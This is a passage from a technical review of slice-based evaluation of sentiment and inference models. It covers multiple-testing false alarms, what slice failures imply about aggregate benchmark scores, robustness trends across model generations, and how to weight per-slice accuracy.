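For each word in about 80 million words of text, Tjuatja and Neubig combined an embedding of the word in its context with the probabilities that the two models gave it into one list of numbers. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each list from a few of 3,000 features. A word can activate several features, whereas Domino puts each example in one slice. They kept the features on which the two models' probabilities clearly differed, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe the words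 that activated each one most strongly. They corrected or discarded descriptions that didn't fit.

In a comparison of versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2, larger models were better at predicting dialect and old-fashioned spellings, and versions trained for chat were better at predicting conversational phrases. The chat version of the smaller Llama 2 was much worse than the original at predicting the text overall, but better on 17 of the 26 features that distinguished the two.

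As a check, they used eight features to predict which of two models would produce a certain string more often when writing freely, and six of the predictions were correct. This work doesn't measure sentiment or inference, and both model families are now old. A researcher could compare two prompted models on reviews in a similar way, but a model that predicts words better in a given context may not judge opinions better there.

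### False alarms from testing many slices

A search that tests many slices will flag some by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, a test flags one in 20 of the slices on which the model has no real weakness. Chung and colleagues point out that with eight such slices, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%.

In the Salesforce case study, performance "degraded significantly" on 12 of 172 slices. If the model had no real weakness and each slice had a 5% chance of being flagged, chance alone would produce about nine false alarms (172 × 0.05 = 8.6). Twelve or more would occur about 15% of the time if the tests were independent. The count of 12 would then be weak evidence that the model had real trouble with any topic.

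However, the 5% level is an assumption, because Goel and colleagues name no test and may have used "significantly" to mean "substantially". A test for both unusually high and unusually low scores at that level would flag only about four slices as low by chance. Slice size also matters, because chance could easily produce an 18-point drop somewhere among 172 slices of 20 texts each, but not if each slice had several hundred.

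The same problem can affect the descriptions of slices. Hua and colleagues link a feature to a slice if the feature is more common there and the difference is significant at the 5% level. With 20 error slices, a feature unrelated to the errors could have up to a 64% chance of being linked to at least one. Half of the features they tested on SST-2, and 69% on MNLI, were significant for at least one slice, so chance may account for many of these links.

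The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 172 slices, a gap counts only if it is significant at the 0.03% level, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The stricter threshold also misses more real gaps. If overall accuracy is 85% and a slice has 100 texts, accuracy on the slice has to be about 12 points lower to count, instead of about six.

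Slice Finder uses alpha-investing, a less strict method that limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices it reports. It starts with an allowance for error, uses some of it on each test, and regains some when a test succeeds. Under any of these methods, large slices pass more easily. In an example from *FreaAI* (2021), a model had 69% accuracy on a slice of 122 people and 80% on a slice of 8,538, and the larger slice was stronger evidence of a weakness despite its smaller gap.

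Another solution is to search for gaps in one half of the data and retest them on the other half. If none of the 172 slices had a real gap, about nine would pass the first test, but on average fewer than one of those would pass the second. The second half also gives a fairer estimate of the size of a gap, because it was not used to select the slice. However, halving the data makes every margin of error about 40% wider, which is a serious problem for a set as small as SST-2's 872 development sentences.

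SEAL's label "club reviews" was suggested by high-loss reviews from the same evaluation set, and up to 24 of them could be among the group's 57 errors. Without those 24, the group would have 33 errors in 550 reviews, or 6%, barely more than the overall 5%. Removing only errors biases this estimate downward, but the original 10% is probably too high. Club reviews that weren't used in the search would give a fair estimate.

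When testing a slice on new data, researchers must decide which examples belong to it from its description alone. A clustering rule that uses the gold label and the prediction may select errors again. Researchers also need to check the gold labels, because a gap caused by wrong labels will probably appear in both halves of the data.

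## What slice failures show about an aggregate score

Many papers that find a failing slice go on to criticise the benchmark that missed it. Their argument usually has this form:

1. The model scores high on the benchmark.
2. It fails on slice S.
3. Anyone who had mastered the task would pass S.
4. So the score overstates how well the model has mastered the task.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that benchmark scores are the standard evidence for claiming that a language model has some ability, so it matters a lot whether this argument works.

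The first premise is rarely disputed. An MNLI score of 84% may look less impressive given that a classifier can get 54% from the hypothesis alone, but BERT still got 84% of the items right. The second and third premises need checking case by case.

### Did the model really fail?

A model can appear to fail because the slice has only a handful of examples, because the gold labels are wrong, or because a two-class model is tested on three classes. It can also appear to fail because the test changes the right answer without anyone noticing. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) found this problem in adversarial attacks, which edit a text until the model changes its answer, in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*.

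Researchers normally count an attack as successful if it changes a correct prediction. Gupta and colleagues also required that GPT-4 judge the correct label to be unchanged by the edit, and that a classifier trained to detect altered text not flag the example. With these conditions added, the TextFooler attack's success rate against the largest GPT-2 model on MNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%.

Much of that drop is due to the detector, which was trained on TextFooler's own edits. The labels were also a serious problem. For three of the five attacks, about 40% of the edits changed the correct label, averaged over 19 models. GPT-4 gets 10% to 20% of these judgments wrong, so the figure is rough. One of the researchers also read a sample of TextFooler's MNLI examples and found 35% too garbled or ambiguous to label.

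Simple hand-written templates are much safer because a person can check the label once for the whole template. CheckList's sentence about the plane and most of the HANS templates pass this check.

### Would a competent reader pass?

The third premise is a claim about people, so researchers can test it by giving people the same items as the models. In one of the clearest cases, the contrast sets for IMDb reviews, people did about as well on the edited reviews as on the originals, while BERT's accuracy fell by almost ten points.

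HANS supports the premise less well. Crowdworkers got about a quarter of its items wrong, so "anyone" is too strong for this dataset, although trained linguists made few errors.

The premise can fail completely for test sets built from a model's errors, such as ANLI. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that even a careful annotator will sometimes disagree with the majority label, because many inference items have more than one defensible answer. If a test contained only the items on which that annotator disagreed, the annotator would score 0% regardless of how well they read.

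Mastery also comes in degrees. Even a good reader occasionally misses a negation, so a model can make a few errors on a slice and still have mastered the skill, but not if it fails 85% of the time on sentences a child could follow.

### What exactly does the score overstate?

Suppose all three premises hold. The conclusion that the score "overstates mastery" could still mean any of three things, and they need different evidence.

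A slice failure almost never means that the aggregate score is wrong for the benchmark's own distribution. If one sentence in a thousand in SST-2 had the form "I thought it would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT's failure rate of 84.8% on such sentences would lower its score by less than 0.1 points, and its score of 92.7% would already include that loss. Bad labels, a small test set or test items that leaked into the training data can make a score wrong for its own distribution.

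A slice failure could mean that the aggregate score is a poor guide to performance on other data, depending on how common the slice is there. The lexical overlap heuristic rarely fails on MNLI because of how crowdworkers write false sentences. A program that checks summaries against their sources would encounter cases where the heuristic fails whenever a summary confused who did what to whom. The same failure might never matter in a program that sorts reviews by topic. A challenge set can show that the weakness exists, but someone has to examine the new data to find out how much it affects performance there.

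Finally, it could mean that the benchmark does not measure understanding. A failing slice can be important even if it is rare, because it can change how to interpret the right answers on other slices. BERT got nearly all the entailment items in HANS right, but it also answered "entailment" to most of the items where this was wrong, so its right answers are weak evidence of grammatical knowledge. The failures suggest that word overlap produced many of the right answers too.

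BERT initially failed on HANS examples with swapped subjects and objects, but it could handle them after training on other HANS templates. The original failure therefore showed only that BERT was not using the relevant ability on this task, not that it lacked the ability.

### The case against aggregate scores

Tal Linzen, one of the creators of HANS, argues in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020) that the behaviour of deep learning systems on cases from a new distribution is "unpredictable and inconsistent with that of humans". The 100 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds support the "unpredictable" part of this claim, since models with nearly equal MNLI scores scored very differently on the swapped sentences in HANS.

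In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) call evaluation for many language tasks "broken". Unreliable and biased systems score so high on standard benchmarks that researchers with a better system have little room to demonstrate it. But they reject the popular remedy of building test sets that current models fail. They argue that such sets guarantee low scores but obscure the abilities a benchmark should measure. They prefer better-designed datasets with more reliable labels, more examples and more attention to social bias.

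Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to the claims people base on the scores. Their title refers to a Sesame Street book about a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world, and they think GLUE resembles this museum. GLUE's creators presented it as a test of general-purpose language understanding, but they used tasks that happened to be available rather than selecting them according to a theory of language understanding. In psychology's terms, GLUE lacks construct validity, meaning that what it measures does not match well with what it is supposed to measure.

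This objection doesn't depend on slice failures. Perfect accuracy on every slice of SST-2 would show that a model can classify sentences from film reviews, but a claim about language in general would still need other evidence. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for narrower purposes. Slice failures matter most to their argument when someone has already made a broad claim, such as "this model understands negation", because one clear counterexample is enough to refute it.

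### Underclaiming

Bowman, who helped create SNLI and MNLI, warns about the opposite mistake. Researchers "underclaim" when they make current systems sound less capable than they are, often by citing failures of much older models.

The main example concerns SQuAD, a reading test on which a system answers questions about a passage. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that adding a distracting sentence to the passage made the best systems fail. Papers were still citing this result years later as a fact about neural networks in general, and Bowman lists Linzen's claim about deep learning systems among the examples. By then the systems had improved a lot:

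| System | Year | SQuAD (F1) | With distracting sentences (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 |
| BERT, base | 2018 | 87 | 64 |
| XLNet, base | 2019 | 89 | 69 |

The gap between the two tests shrank from 42 points to 20 in two years but did not disappear, so the table partly supports both sides.

Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers analysing pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None of them tested a model released after the summer of 2019, and five tested only BERT. The median delay between a model's release and its analysis was almost three years. Such delays have good reasons, since careful analysis is slow and researchers want to reproduce known effects. But a reader who compares the newest models' successes with the published failures is comparing different generations of models.

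The evidence on sentiment and inference has the same problem, because most of the largest and best-documented failures belong to BERT and its contemporaries, and researchers have repeated few of those tests on the strongest models of 2026. Bowman proposes that anyone who describes a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is significantly less capable than the current best, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one. A description of the failures on CheckList's sentence about the plane would then say that a 2018 encoder and three commercial services from 2019 failed, that current models are far more capable, and that testers wrote the sentence to expose a suspected weakness.

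Bowman cares about this partly for a practical reason. A company that sees its classifier working well will not believe a researcher who says it cannot handle language, and may then ignore the same researcher's accurate warning that the classifier treats some groups of people unfairly.

### Do old and new scores rise together?

An aggregate score could overstate performance on new data and still rank models correctly. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this with more than 3,000 trained models, plotting each model's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy on data from a different source.

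They first converted each accuracy with the probit function, written Φ⁻¹, which gives the point on a standard bell curve that has the stated share of the curve below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale, most of the plots were close to straight lines:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ m × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on old data) + c

If m is 0.7 and c is 0, for example, a model with 90% on the old data will get about 82% on the new data, and a model with 95% will get about 87%. Both old scores overstate accuracy on the new data, but the model that scored higher on the old data still scores higher on the new data.

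The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models tested on two similar collections of small photographs, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, length of training or amount of training data mostly moved it along the line rather than off it.

Miller and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They assume that each class of examples forms a bell-shaped cloud in a space with many dimensions, and that the clouds shift in a random direction in the new data. That direction is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the one a simple linear classifier uses to separate the classes. The shift therefore hardly affects the classifier's accuracy beyond what the line predicts, and the remaining deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

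This explanation assumes that nobody chose the direction with the classifiers in mind. The line can fail to hold if an adversary who knows the models chooses it. A sample of reviews from another website is closer to a random change, while HANS is closer to the adversarial case because its sentences were chosen to make a suspected shortcut fail.

The line also did not hold in some cases without an adversary. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, a model must recognise tumours in samples from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. This resembles the variation among the 100 BERT models.

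Miller and colleagues ran all their own experiments on images, though they cite concurrent work that found similar trends in language tasks. Yuan and colleagues found mixed results on text. Sentiment scores on old and new data rose together, but ANLI scores at first fell as MNLI scores rose.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives one possible reason for a reversal like this. Noisy data combined with "nuisance" features, which are irrelevant to the task, can make the correlation negative, and shortcuts can add to the problem. MNLI has both disputed labels and strong shortcuts, but it is unclear whether they caused the fall in ANLI scores, especially since ANLI's items were chosen to make models trained on MNLI fail.

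### Do better models close the gaps?

Gupta and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether failures disappear as models improve. They searched 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 for common pairs of training and test data, and kept 101 of them. They then fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, including RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-2, OPT and T5.

For 14 pairs of datasets, at least one model scored over 90% on the standard test and lost no more than three points on the other dataset. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these pairs are no longer useful for studying robustness. Judging by their detailed results, eight of the 14 involve sentiment and six involve inference.

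Most of the sentiment pairs test a model on text from a different source than its training data. The largest T5 model, trained on SST-2, scored 96.0% there, 95.3% on IMDb, 95.7% on Amazon reviews and 97.5% on Yelp. But one pair is SST-2 and the Rotten Tomatoes dataset, whose snippets were used to make the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Doing well on both shows little about how a model handles a new source.

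Of the six inference pairs, only the one from MNLI to SNLI is an ordinary change of dataset. Two use the lexical overlap part of HANS, and three use small categories from GLUE's handmade diagnostic examples. The score on one of those categories, 89.29%, matches 25 correct answers out of 28, so its margin of error is more than ten points. On a dataset of inferences about dialogue, every model trained on MNLI lost at least 14 points.

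The rule for calling a pair solved is also generous, since only one of 19 models has to succeed. And a small gap is not always a good sign. Among the models trained on MNLI, a small OPT model had the smallest gap on the subsequence part of HANS, partly because its MNLI score was lower than the others' to begin with. It scored 74.4% on MNLI and 56.1% on HANS.

Gupta and colleagues also tested models on challenge sets and report the best result among models with at least 85% accuracy on their standard test. The next table compares these results with those of the older models described earlier. The best model can differ from row to row.

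| Test | Older models (%) | Best model in Gupta and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews revised by crowdworkers | 88.3 (BERT) | 94.5 |
| IMDb reviews edited by researchers | 84.2 (BERT) | 95.7 |
| Inference, one word replaced | 51.9–83.5 | 97.9 |
| Inference, antonyms | 6.3–36.4 | 89.1 |
| Inference, "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 47.2–58.3 | 83.1 |
| Inference, "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 39.5–52.4 | 76.8 |
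| HANS, lexical overlap | 55.5 (BERT) | 98.9 |
| HANS, subsequence | 51.5 (BERT) | 70.3 |
| HANS, constituent | 57.0 (BERT) | 71.2 |
| ANLI, without training on it | 31.1 (RoBERTa) | 49.6–66.0, depending on the round |

Sentiment classifiers no longer have much trouble with edited reviews. Gupta and colleagues describe them as robust to stress tests, but their only stress tests for sentiment were these two sets of film reviews, and they did not try CheckList's sentiment sentences. Tweets were still difficult for the models trained on IMDb, which all lost at least 7.8 points on them.

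The inference results are more uneven. Problems with vocabulary, such as opposites, have mostly gone, but problems with negation remain. Adding "and true is true" to the premise five times now lowers the score by only about a point, while adding "and false is not true" to the hypothesis still lowers it by about 14 points, so strange wording no longer explains much of the loss. The models in this study are from 2023 or earlier, but the label cue that Gururangan and colleagues described in 2018 had evidently persisted through a hundredfold increase in model size.

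The paper's main table wrongly gives 98.9% for "all" of HANS, repeating the lexical overlap score. The three parts are the same size and average 80.1%. The appendix shows that each part's score came from a different model trained on SNLI. If each is the best score for its part, no single model can have exceeded 80.1% overall. The same error affects the total for the edited IMDb reviews, which the table gives as 99.6% although the parts average about 97.7%. The totals in two other tables are true averages.

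On HANS, better training data helped more than model size did. A T5 model with 11 billion parameters, trained on WANLI, scored 92.0% overall and at least 79% on each part. It scored only 78.3% on WANLI's own test, so someone comparing headline scores would probably have passed it over. It did worse on SNLI items that crowdworkers had revised, scoring 76.2% compared with 82.9% for the best model trained on the older data. Gupta and colleagues count this as robust because the model scored only two points below its standard test result, though a user would get more wrong answers from it than from the other model.

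Two further experiments in the paper are only indirectly relevant to sentiment analysis and inference. In the CheckList experiment, Gupta and colleagues used 53 tests of whether a model can recognise duplicate questions. All 19 models scored above 89% on the standard benchmark, but none reached 95% on more than 24 of the tests. The largest T5 model scored below 60% on eight tests. Larger models usually did better, though not always, and newer models with 13 billion parameters brought no improvement.

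For contrast sets, the researchers prompted Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, with eight examples. Its consistency, the share of sets in which it got every version right, remained low on every dataset except IMDb, the only sentiment dataset, where it was well above BERT's. Asking the model to explain its reasoning did not help. None of the datasets tested natural language inference, so the low consistency is mainly evidence about reading comprehension and related tasks.

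### Do scores predict performance on other tasks?

Recent work addresses this question directly by comparing how models rank on a benchmark with how they rank on tasks that should need the same ability. Psychologists call agreement between the two criterion validity. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran 23 open models from six families on four commonsense reasoning benchmarks and eight other tasks. The tasks included classifying types of sarcasm and two sets of items from an inference dataset, on implicature (what a speaker implies) and presupposition (what a sentence takes for granted), but the study did not include SST-2 or MNLI.

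The benchmarks were good predictors for two tasks: tracking a character's false belief and judging whether a series of physical events is plausible. For the rest, the results were weak or depended on the measure used, and some correlations on implicature were negative. On average, a model's rank differed by about six positions between a benchmark and a task, which is not much better than the roughly 7.7 expected from two random rankings of 23 models.

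Even the good predictions may reflect general ability. When Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and scores on three unrelated benchmarks, none of the correlations remained statistically significant. But with only 23 models, this analysis could easily miss a real effect. Several tasks also had very few items, only 31 in one case, which adds random error to the scores and makes any two rankings look less alike.

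They also tested reworked versions of the four benchmarks, two that leave out flawed items and two that paraphrase the original items. Scores on these versions predicted performance on the other tasks no better than scores on the originals did. Cleaning up labels is worth doing for its own sake, but it doesn't necessarily make a score more informative about other tasks.

*One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports a related problem with benchmarks of economically valuable work. Structural tests, which check whether scores behave as if they measured one ability, and predictive tests lead to different conclusions about whether the benchmarks are valid. Equivalent studies for sentiment and inference would have to rank current models on SST-2 or MNLI and then on real reviews, complaints or summaries.

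### Which number to report

A researcher who wants to report more than the average has several options, and each favours a different kind of model.

| What to report | What it rewards | What it can conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Getting common kinds of text right | Failure on rare slices |
| Worst-group accuracy | Improving the weakest group | Losses in the other groups, and any slice that cuts across them |
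| A low percentile, such as the reviewer at the 10th percentile | Working acceptably for most writers | How badly the model does for the writers below that point |
| A table of all slices | No particular kind of model | Slices that nobody thought to list |

Ranking training methods by worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy can reverse their order. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training BERT after three epochs, standard training was 1.4 points more accurate than group DRO on average but almost 12 points less accurate on the worst group.

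Worst-group accuracy is also sensitive to chance. If a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of ten slices, and each slice has 50 examples, the lowest of the ten measured scores will be about 83% or 84% on average. Adding more small slices lowers the reported score further, even though the model hasn't changed. A low percentile of accuracy across writers is similarly sensitive to chance when each writer contributes only a few texts.

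A full table avoids forcing one ranking on everyone, but readers still have to decide which rows matter. In effect they choose a weight v for each slice and compute

Score = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + v₃a₃ + …

where each a is the accuracy on a slice. The ordinary average is a special case in which the weights are the slices' shares of the benchmark. Worst-group accuracy puts all the weight on one slice.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 customer messages, 50 of which are complaints phrased with a negation. Model A misclassifies 20 of these complaints and 30 of the other messages, so its accuracy is 95%. Model B misclassifies 8 of the complaints and 62 of the others, so its accuracy is 93%. Model A is better if all errors are equally harmful, but Model B is better if misclassifying one of these complaints is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as any other error. No benchmark can determine which model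 is better for the company, because that depends on the messages it receives and how harmful each kind of error is.

Benchmark creators are poorly placed to decide how much each slice should count toward an aggregate score. The share of each kind of inference in MNLI comes from the writing habits of 387 crowdworkers, and nobody chose those shares to reflect which inferences matter. The people who use a model are better placed, because they can count how often each kind of text occurs in their own data and they know more about the consequences of errors.

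Operators should not always be the ones to decide how much each error counts, however. If a company has few customers who write Indian English, weighting by frequency would let it accept very poor accuracy for them. Bowman notes that models are often useful and harmful at once, especially when the operator is not the one who is harmed. When the slices are groups of people, those groups, or a regulator acting for them, need to take part in setting the weights. They can only do so if developers publish the accuracy and the number of examples for every slice.
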